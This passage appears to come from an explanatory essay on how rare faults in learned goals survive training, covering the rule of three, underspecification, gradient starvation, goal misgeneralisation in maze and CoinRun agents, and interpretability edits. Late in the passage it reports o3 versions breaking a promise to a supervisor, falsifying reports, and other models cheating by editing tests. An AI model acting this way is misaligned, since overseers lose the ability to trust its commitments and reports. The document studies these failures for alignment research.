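The fault has a 99.7% chance of never showing in training, but is almost certain to show afterwards. A network could also have many faults of this kind. If it had a thousand, each as rare as this one, about three would show in training.

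Testing before release has the same difficulty. If the detector fires falsely at rate r, the chance of no false firings in N independent tests is (1 − r)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−rN). This equals 5% when rN is about 3. So if N tests produce no false firings, we can say with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

After 10 million clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10 million. A billion uses at that rate would produce 300 false firings. The later rate in the table is about 2.7 in 10 million, so a developer could correctly report 10 million clean tests and still get about 270 false firings in a billion uses. The developer would need 3 billion clean tests to lower the bound to one expected firing in a billion uses. Methods for estimating rare behaviour in language models try to use fewer tests than simply counting failures requires.

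The bound also holds only if the tests resemble later use. Ten million tests in June cannot reveal a fault that appears only in January. And if the agent moves to a microbiology laboratory where one plan in 100 involves bacteria that can trigger the fault, a billion plans will produce about 27,000 false firings, roughly 90 times what the bound allows. The bound is still correct for the mix of plans that the developer tested.

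### Many networks fit the same data

These calculations explain how a fault could survive, but not why a network would have it in the first place. One reason is that training data rarely determine a single network. Many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well but compute their answers differently, so they can disagree on new data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as underspecification, a term taken from D'Amour and colleagues. The detector that counts every outline and the one that stops at the first are a small example.

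Underspecification allows an arbitrary trigger like the bacteria, but gives no reason to expect that one in particular. Suppose a network has 10,000 concepts, and a trigger combines an organism and a shape, both chosen from those concepts, with a day of the year. That makes 36.5 billion possible combinations. If each had a one in ten billion chance of being a trigger, the network would have between three and four triggers on average, but a guess at any particular one would almost certainly be wrong. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights might also have different faults.

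The bacteria example is more plausible as a stand-in for this class of faults than as a prediction. The one-in-ten-billion figure is invented, and nobody in the debate offers a way to estimate the real value.

Memorisation is another possible source of arbitrary triggers. In the comments under Turner's diamond essay, Quintin Pope said that gradient descent readily memorises exceptions to a simple rule rather than finding a more complex rule that covers them. If someone mislabelled a photograph of bacteria as a diamond, a network could memorise that photograph and respond to others like it. The fault would then come from an error in training, but one so rare that an audit might easily miss it.

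### The preference for simple features

Training also favours some of the networks that fit the data over others. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues review work on which patterns networks learn first. Simple linear networks first learn the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and these patterns are also the most stable. Small language models learn which word tends to follow which before they learn longer sequences, and only later learn to match nested brackets. On this view, a network trained on jewellery would learn "shiny" before it learned what distinguishes a diamond from glass.

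For a more exact account, they turn to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. It compares solutions by how well they fit n training examples and by how complex they are. Leaving out smaller terms, each solution has a cost of

n · ℓ + λ · ln n

where ℓ is its average error and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower cost is more probable. The error term grows in proportion to n, whereas the complexity term grows much more slowly, so a simple solution with some errors can win when data are few and lose when there are more.

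Suppose that each of two faults makes the detector simpler by 10 units of λ, and that each false firing adds 1 to the total error. After 10 million plans, the simpler detector has an advantage of 10 × ln(10,000,000), or about 161. If the first fault is a response to shiny things that goes wrong on one plan in a thousand, it adds 10,000 to the error, far more than 161, so training favors the sound detector. We'd expect the bacteria fault to cause only 0.003 false firings in that many plans, and so add 0.003 to the error. The detector with this fault keeps its advantage until training reaches about a trillion plans.

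This explanation works only if the faulty detector is simpler than a sound one. The detector that counts all outlines may be simpler than one with a cap, so a preference for simplicity would favour that kind of fault. A detector with a special exception for one organism on one day would be more complex than a sound one, so the same preference would count against it. Under this theory, triggers that follow from a simple rule, such as "shiny" or "many diamond shapes", are therefore more likely than triggers that need a separate rule. The date in Turner's example is the hardest part to explain this way.

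The formula also describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent may not find the settings that this learner rates most probable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that the theory has still been a useful guide, in experiments, to how structure develops in real networks.

Wentworth made a less formal version of the argument to Turner. He said that what matters about a labelling error is how short a "sentence" describes it in the network's internal language, because the network can pick up a short one without modelling the labellers. We can measure this length in bits. Choosing one concept out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so "shiny" takes 13. The bacteria rule specifies an organism, a shape and one day of the year, which takes about 35. If every extra bit halves the chance that a network learns a rule, it is about 3.65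 million times less likely to learn the bacteria rule than the shiny one, before the training data is considered.

A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a forum essay about how behaviour spreads during reward training, gives another example of a systematic error. An AI trained to promote dumbbells might learn to promote dumbbells with arms attached, because pictures usually show them that way. Similarly, a diamond detector might respond best to diamonds mounted on rings, and so respond more strongly to a ring with a glass stone than to a loose diamond.

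### Gradient starvation

A network may keep a proxy because the proxy already works. In the toy rule for reward training, every update contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the agent's probability of approaching the object. The factor is 0.5 at the start, when p = 0.5, and 0.01 when p = 0.99. Once the agent approaches almost every diamond because diamonds are shiny, the reward therefore strengthens the diamond detector's connection 50 times more slowly than it did at the start. This is called gradient starvation, in which a feature that already leads to reward leaves little training signal to strengthen other features.

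Gradient starvation predicts a systematic fault, because the feature a network learns first is likely to be a common and easy one such as "shiny". It doesn't predict a response to bacteria. But if a detector already has such a response, starvation makes a replacement less likely, because a more accurate detector would add almost no reward.

It also makes mistakes harder to undo. In the toy rule, the penalty for approaching a white shiny stone is multiplied by the same factor, so an agent that approaches with 99% probability learns 50 times more slowly from each penalty than one that approaches half the time. This is a second reason to do Turner's object swaps early, in addition to the agent's early ignorance of the training process.

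Turner counted starvation as a benefit because it gives the diamond concept "job security" against replacement. Kokotajlo thought this plausible but worried that the agent's own wish to preserve its diamond concept might be the only thing that stops the concept from being replaced. Turner agreed. If starvation does protect the concept, it protects the whole detector, including its response to the bacteria.

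### Exponential growth

Wentworth's conjecture, that a shard's weight grows exponentially with the number of bits it correctly predicts, has a close parallel in biology. Let xᵢ be shard i's share of control over the agent, fᵢ its fitness, meaning how well it does in training, and f̄ the average fitness over all shards. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population, is

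d(ln xᵢ)/dt = fᵢ − f̄

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) explains that this equation also performs a Bayesian update. In that reading, each shard is a hypothesis, and its share is the hypothesis's probability given the evidence so far. The average cancels out of the ratio of two shards' shares, which grows as e^((f₁ − f₂)t). A constant advantage therefore produces exponential growth, as Wentworth expected.

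The replicator equation is also linked to reward training. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), some learning rules turn into this equation as their learning rate approaches zero, including one that Börgers and Sarin analysed in 1997. The result holds only for particular rules, so it doesn't establish that shards in a large network follow the equation.

If a shard's relative weight doubled with each bit by which it predicted rewards better than its rival, training would be very sensitive to small errors that recur but would do almost nothing about an error that never comes up. Suppose trainers reward the agent for approaching a convincing fake in one plan in 10,000, and the "looks like diamond" shard predicts each of those rewards one bit better than the diamond shard. Over 10 million plans it gains 1,000 bits, which multiplies its relative weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number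 with 302 digits. Now suppose a shard with a sound detector competes with one that has the bacteria fault, and gains one bit each time the fault occurs. The fault is so rare that the sound shard can expect to gain only 0.003 bits, which increases its relative weight by 0.2%.

Wentworth said that even without exponential growth, a proxy could win if training were long and varied, if gradient descent were good enough at finding the best fit that imperfect shards died out, if the proxy were a more natural concept than the target, or if the strongest shard took full control. Each of these would help a proxy that fits the rewards better than the target does, but a detector with the bacteria fault fits the rewards no better than a sound detector would.

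The comparison with biology also assumes that a network contains distinct things that compete. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began by treating circuits as units of selection and came to doubt that this addresses the hard part of the problem. The predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious definitions don't seem consistent with each other. In the outline detector, for example, it's unclear whether the fault is a separate competitor or one aspect of a successful competitor.

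### What spreads when training is varied

Wentworth's conjecture compares shards by how well they fit the rewards. Newer work also examines how much the variety of training matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait, meaning any tendency of a model, more or less common during reward training. Researchers can then measure explanations that they have mostly argued about in words. The team tested the framework on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward, over strategies that suit only one.

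*Physics of RL* shows how this could happen in a simpler model. On each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and the one the AI uses more often improves faster. Practice in one environment also helps in similar environments. If reasoning about reward gives better results at first and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it becomes more common as the number of environments grows. Even if it is very rare at first, it can become the main approach if training is varied enough. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed rises in a nearly straight line as the starting frequency falls.

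The advantage of fitting the rewards better lasts longer in Wentworth's picture than in the toy model. In his, the shard that fits the rewards best keeps gaining, so a rival that starts a thousand times stronger delays it by only about ten bits. In the toy model, both approaches eventually reach the same maximum performance. If the task-specific skill improves quickly enough, reasoning about reward loses its advantage before it takes over, and the early leader can stay ahead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also examines these "rich-get-richer" effects and how they depend on the model's state before reward training begins.

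A diamond detector is useful in all of Turner's training environments, so varied training should favour it too, but only for what it does during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to work out how strongly training selects for a pattern of thought, by identifying the actions the pattern would lead to and tracing how far those actions help it to have influence once the AI is in use. If the trigger never comes up in training, detectors with and without the bacteria fault lead to the same actions, so training selects for both equally. The fault spreads along with the detector, much as a harmless gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one.

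More variety also gives the trigger more chances to appear. Suppose the trainers divide the 10 million plans equally among 1,000 environments, and one of these is a laboratory where one plan in 100 involves the right bacteria. Training then includes about 100 bacteria plans, with about a 24% chance that at least one falls on the right day. That is much higher than 0.3%, but training would probably still miss the fault. A response to shiny things, by contrast, would show up in most of the environments.

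The evidence from real models is mixed, and it concerns reward-seeking rather than faulty concepts. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reward training. They taught each version that its grader liked one thing and that some other authority, such as its users, liked another. Later versions more often chose what the grader liked. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the same experiment found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training. The two models differ in too many ways for these results to show whether reward training generally has this effect.

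*Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that getting better at a task does not help the AI when it reasons about reward. It proposes testing these assumptions on small models in which researchers can set the size of each advantage. In a similar experiment, researchers could give a detector a harmless fault and measure whether varied training removes or spreads it.

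### How a hidden fault appears late

In the worked example, false firings increase from 0.003 to 270, mostly because the agent meets new situations. If the share of plans involving bacteria had stayed at one in 10 million, a billion later plans would have produced only 0.27 false firings. The agent's new work multiplies that number by 1,000. An agent that moves from a jewellery workshop to a laboratory can meet a trigger often even if its detector has not changed.

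A wider search has a similar effect even if the agent's job stays the same. Suppose an agent compares ten plans for each of a million decisions in training, which gives the 10 million plans in the example. If it later makes another million decisions but compares 10,000 plans for each, it considers 10 billion plans. Even at the original rate of one in 10 million, we'd expect about three of these to involve the right bacteria on the right day. The optimiser's curse then makes the agent likely to choose one of them.

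A change in the world model can create a false firing. The detector responds to what the world model predicts, and early in training the world model might represent a colony of bacteria as one blurred diamond shape. The outline input is then 1, and the detector does not fire. Later the world model learns to represent each of the twelve shapes separately, the input rises to 12, and the same detector responds with 10. A test of the same plan before the change would have shown no false firing.

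Turner's AI is vulnerable to this problem because it keeps learning about the world while protecting its diamond concept from further training. Even if it freezes the detector's weights, the meaning of the detector's inputs can still change as the world model improves. If it lets the weights adjust, training can correct the detector only for situations the agent still encounters.

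## Controlled experiments on agents trained to reach a goal

By controlling the situations an agent meets, researchers can study how faults survive training. Several groups have trained agents in games where a proxy and the intended goal always go together, then separated them to see which the agent follows. Most of these agents are small networks that choose moves from images of the screen. They can't reflect on their own values, and the researchers picked the proxies in advance, so the experiments are more relevant to faults like "shiny" than to the diamond-shaped bacteria.

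### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. For example, an agent that goes straight to the wrong corner of an unfamiliar maze has misgeneralised, whereas one that gets stuck has lost a capability.

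Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 generated levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

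An agent that only runs right will still pick up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and compares the trained agent with a baseline to measure this effect. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it could have reached a success rate near 60% without seeking the coin at all.

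A little variety in training largely fixed this fault. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere.

An agent can also keep relying on a proxy that sometimes fails during training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed in increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested on levels with twice as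 many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the last chests.

Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path to tell whether the agent had a wrong goal or was incompetent. The first assumes that the agent is heading for some square on a grid, and the second assumes that it follows a fixed rule based on what is in front of it. For an agent that walked to the goal's old location, the first explanation made the path about 8 million times more probable than the second did. For an agent that wandered, the second explanation fit slightly better. The method requires a list of possible goals, which is easy to make for a small grid. In a large environment, the calculation becomes impractical, and nobody would think to list a goal as odd as "bacteria on the third Tuesday".

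### Two parts of one agent

The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic's predictions helped train the actor. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much higher reward near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

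Pope hoped that differences among an agent's shards would protect it from any one faulty concept. Here two parts of an agent learned different proxies from the same rewards, but neither responded to the coin, so the differences between them could not have led the agent to it. Both parts also took their input from the same image-processing layers. The result fits Wentworth's warning that imperfect proxies tend to fail under the same conditions, although one game is not enough to establish how often that happens.

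### Colour channels

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way. The training rewards don't determine which choice is right, so the test measures which property the agent's detector relied on. It seems to have relied on colour more than shape.

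Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found problems with that test. The game shrinks each image from 512 pixels wide to 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The gem and the line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

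The researchers built a simpler five-by-five maze with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one moving at random.

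An agent walking to one object sometimes steps on the other along the way. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

The first agent trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and so did most of the other 99. But when the line was green instead of red, many chose the line. A general preference for colour over shape would not explain this, because neither line was yellow.

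The explanation they proposed lies in how the game stores images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible | – |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | – |
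| Red line | Visible | – | – |
| Green line | – | Visible | – |
| Blue line | – | – | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red channel or the green one. An agent that uses only green can't see a red line, and one that uses only red can't see a green line, so in both cases it goes to the gem. Its apparent preference for yellow may therefore be an inability to see the alternative. Nothing in training favours one channel over the other, except that the game's textured backgrounds contain uneven amounts of each colour. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

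Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested whether the channel explains the original result by having each agent choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that favour green lines over red should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They did, but the preference for green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in the preference for the gem.

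In one control experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only one colour channel is useful in this task, so they expected no ambiguity about the goal. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain this split. Colour channels account well for much of the behaviour in the maze, but something else also differs between seeds.

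### Outliers among retrained agents

The choice of colour channel is a small example of underspecification. To see how unusual the agents' solutions can get, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. They gave each agent 1,000 levels for each of 11 pairs of objects.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were visible in only one channel. Agent-8894, from an earlier batch trained on yellow lines, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as though it had learned something about both shape and colour.

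Agent-1983, which was trained on red lines against black, is the oddest case for a theory of detectors. A red line doesn't appear in the blue channel, yet the agent competently pursued a blue line when it could have gone to a green one. Like the bacteria, the blue line attracts the agent even though it was absent from training and had never led to reward.

If one agent in 512 has a given quirk, an experiment with 100 agents has about an 82% chance of missing it. A company that trains a single large model has no models from other seeds to compare it with. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that frontier models might have similar outliers, but repeating their experiment at that scale would be infeasible.

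Few networks have these quirks, but Agent-439 shows its unusual preference in level after level, so a few dozen trials reveal it. The fault in Turner's example, by contrast, appears only in rare situations. If an agent completes 1,000 levels without misbehaving, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A maze agent that misbehaved on one level in a million would almost certainly have looked normal in every scatter plot.

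### How earlier goals persist

Turner's AI learns early on to seek diamonds and keeps that goal through later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how goals from one stage of training affect the next. Their maze agents learned to reach shapes (diamonds, crosses, plusses and rings) coloured black, red or blue.

Researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them in a second stage with a red or black goal, which gave 108 agents in all. The tests covered all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The objects included one colour and two shapes that did not appear in training.

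The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had not been trained to rank objects.

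Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result. The results may differ because a yellow gem shares both its colour channels with a yellow line, while a red line shares only one. Training on one feature also sometimes raised or lowered the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion.

To predict these preferences from an agent's training, they built a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its features' values, some faster than others, until the total reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1, the values of shapes rise four times as fast as those of colours, and an agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red ring.

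| Value of | After the red diamond | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| "Diamond" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Ring" | 0 | 0.64 |
| "Red" | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| A red diamond | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| A red ring | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the second stage, the agent already values the ring a little because it is red, so training adds only the missing 0.8. The ring shape ends up with a value of 0.64, though it would have reached 0.8 if the agent had trained on the red ring alone. The diamond shape keeps its full value, and the agent would still choose a red diamond over the object it just learned to pursue. Brown and Young also observed in their agents that old values persisted, repeated features gained value, and features the agents already valued reduced how much they learned to value new ones.

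The model used the same 57 fitted numbers for every agent and gave good predictions for a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects present. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents well. A simpler version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

This supports Turner's expectation that an early attraction to diamonds can last, but an early attraction to "red" or "shiny" can last in the same way. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and the maze experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek show how much the seed can affect the result. Brown and Young argue that their many similar training histories serve some of the same purpose as repeated seeds.

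The additive model also can't represent the bacteria fault. It can assign values to "bacteria", "diamond-shaped" and "Tuesday", but it can't make their combination valuable if each is worthless by itself. Brown and Young tried a version with values for pairs of features. It predicted less well, but it also left out most of the feature confusion. Testing every pair was possible because there were only 24 objects. With 10,000 concepts there would be about 50 million pairs, and testing each pair 100 times would take 5 billion mazes, not counting combinations of three.

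### The cheese-tracking channels

All these experiments infer what an agent has learned from where it goes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, instead examines the inside of a network. The network, which has 3.5 million weights, is one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. It was trained with cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five region of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner.

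In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. This resembles a shard in Turner's sense, since the pull towards cheese is stronger in some contexts than in others.

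About halfway through the network, activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 squares, called channels. The researchers moved the cheese around a maze and watched which channels changed. In 11 of them, high activity followed the cheese. To check whether the network used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

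If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, that second figure would be close to zero. A stricter test measured the average change in move probabilities across whole mazes. Replacing the channels' activity changed these by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Most of the effect remained in the second case, so the 11 channels evidently carry other information too.

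The researchers then edited the network by hand. Of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, they changed one, in channel 55, setting it to a high value at a place where there was no cheese. The agent often went there instead of to the real cheese. In terms of Turner's example, they had created a false firing and the agent acted on it.

The edit sometimes failed, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. The researchers scored each attempt by the typical probability the agent gave each correct step. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that nobody has found.

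The researchers could also weaken the agent's goal of reaching the cheese. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the agent ran. In many mazes, the agent then behaved as though the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference instead had no effect on cheese-seeking, so the representation isn't a simple control for turning the goal up or down.

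This is the best evidence in the maze work that a goal can depend on identifiable parts of a network, as Turner's diamond story assumes. It also separates two of the bacteria discussion's explanations for bad behaviour. When the unedited agent went to the corner, it had channels that correctly located the cheese, but its concept of cheese did not control its behaviour. After the edit, the signal was wrong. However, the researchers varied where the cheese was, and finding a natural false firing would require searching for other things that activate the same channels.

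### Reading and changing plans

Turner's diamond detector responds to plans, and researchers can sometimes find plans inside a network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports finding them in an agent that plays a box-pushing game. The researchers read the plans using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activity, then altered that activity to make the agent form a different plan.

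Altering the agent's own route succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and altering a box's planned route succeeded in 56% to 81%. With untrained probes, success rates averaged between 4% and 34%. An experimenter could in principle use this technique to insert a harmless bacteria plan and measure how a detector responds, without waiting for the agent to form one.

Plans are harder to read in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested probes on a navigation task. The best probe identified the next move 66.49% of the time, but the best accuracy for a sequence of seven moves was 3.8%. This drop in accuracy would make it difficult to use such probes to study a detector that responds only to the final outcome of a long plan.

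### Training on the levels where a proxy fails

Randomly placing 2% of the coins fixed CoinRun because it gave the agent enough levels where running right failed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a smaller share may not be enough. Let α be the share of training levels where the proxy and the true goal disagree, and let the total reward on a level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the proxy loses no reward on levels where the two agree and at most 1 on levels where they disagree, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can finish training still following the proxy.

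In the worked example of the bacteria, α is about 0.0000000003, and practical training stops far short of that precision.

To fix this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues change which levels the agent practises on. The regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. During training, a program called the adversary picks levels with high regret, so a mouse that ignores the cheese keeps getting mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. They prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels.

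The experiments used three maze games and varied α, the share of levels that expose the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. For ordinary training to work, α had to be at least about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The most advanced combination, which could edit existing levels and used the best possible score on each, was robust in every game at every positive α tested.

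Without that knowledge, an adversary has to estimate regret from the agent's best score so far on a level. In the keys and chests game, this estimate was often misleading because the agent rarely did well by chance on the levels that mattered. One of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training in that game.

An adversary that only replays levels that have already come up will almost certainly have no example of a fault as rare as the bacteria. An adversary that edits levels can do better. In one variant, the method succeeded even with α at zero because edits could create the missing kind of level. This still requires a simulator that can represent the trigger and a reward that is correct when the trigger appears, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both. A trainer who had both for bacteria and dates could penalise the bacteria plan directly once the adversary had found it.

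### Whether training favours the grader

The maze rewards were always correct, so those experiments don't test Wentworth's argument about mistaken rewards. The experiment on OpenAI's language model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users or developers whenever the grader rewards what those people wanted, so the researchers had to make the grader conflict with those people's wishes.

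They did this by changing the model's beliefs. For each claim, they generated about 4,600 articles, memos and other documents and trained the model on them. One copy of the model learned that the grader likes one style of computer code and users like the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the two copies write code differently, the difference shows whose preference influences the model more. They used training because a capable model might recognise the test or disbelieve the claim if it were simply told about the grader in a prompt, though prompting would have been easier.

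The experiments were informative only when the documents described two opposing parties. Early trials described only one. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It generally identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four test sets. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the training was too weak to overcome this.

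They then applied it to four versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The influence of the grader's preferences, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

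| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it had already been acting much as if finishing the task was what counted. In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, the model recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, made the promise and broke it. A test on falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

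Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. Learning to cheat made both models more sensitive to the grader. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

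These results support Wentworth's general worry that reward training can strengthen whatever earns reward at the expense of what people intended, but they don't test his mechanism. A "looks like diamond" shard could become dominant because convincing fakes earned rewards, without the agent knowing that a grader exists. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader change what it does, so they would not count an agent driven by such a shard. A faulty concept wasn't the cause in the promise-breaking transcript either, since the model correctly recalled what the leadership wanted.

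The rise during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and vigji's test of Olmo 3 suggests it may not be general. The method also requires researchers to know which conflict to look for, because they have to write thousands of documents describing each side. o3 is far more capable than a maze agent, but a test of its response to the grader would not uncover a strange response to bacteria that nobody had thought to write about.

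## What individual detectors in trained networks respond to

The maze researchers chose in advance which proxies their agents could learn. Other researchers have examined what individual units respond to in networks trained for ordinary purposes, such as naming the objects in photographs. Many units respond to several unrelated things. Later parts of a network can often distinguish between these things, but researchers have used their knowledge of what a unit responds to in order to make networks give wrong answers.

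### How researchers label a unit

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images or sentences through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the top of the list. If the ten strongest images all show dogs, the unit gets the label "dog". The label can be wrong because the collection may lack the unit's other triggers. If one image in a million shows diamond-shaped bacteria, a collection of 200,000 images has an 18% chance of including any. If it does include one, the method would reveal a fault like the outline detector's. That detector responded ten times as strongly to the colony as to a diamond, so the colony would be at the top of the list.

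In a second method, a program starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them to raise the unit's activity. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, point out that this establishes a cause, since everything in the finished image is there because it made the unit more active. The method also doesn't depend on finding an existing photograph that happens to activate the unit. Applied to the outline detector, it would probably fill the image with diamond shapes and expose the fault. But the program can find one kind of image that strongly activates the unit and miss another. The images also need interpreting. For example, the one for a dog-head unit has a geometry no real dog could have.

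Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe units with logical formulas. They studied 512 units near the end of a network that recognises scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They counted a unit as active wherever its activity was in its own top 0.5%, then compared those places with photographs in which people had marked objects, parts and colours. The score of a description is

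(places where the unit is active and the description is true) ÷ (places where at least one of these holds)

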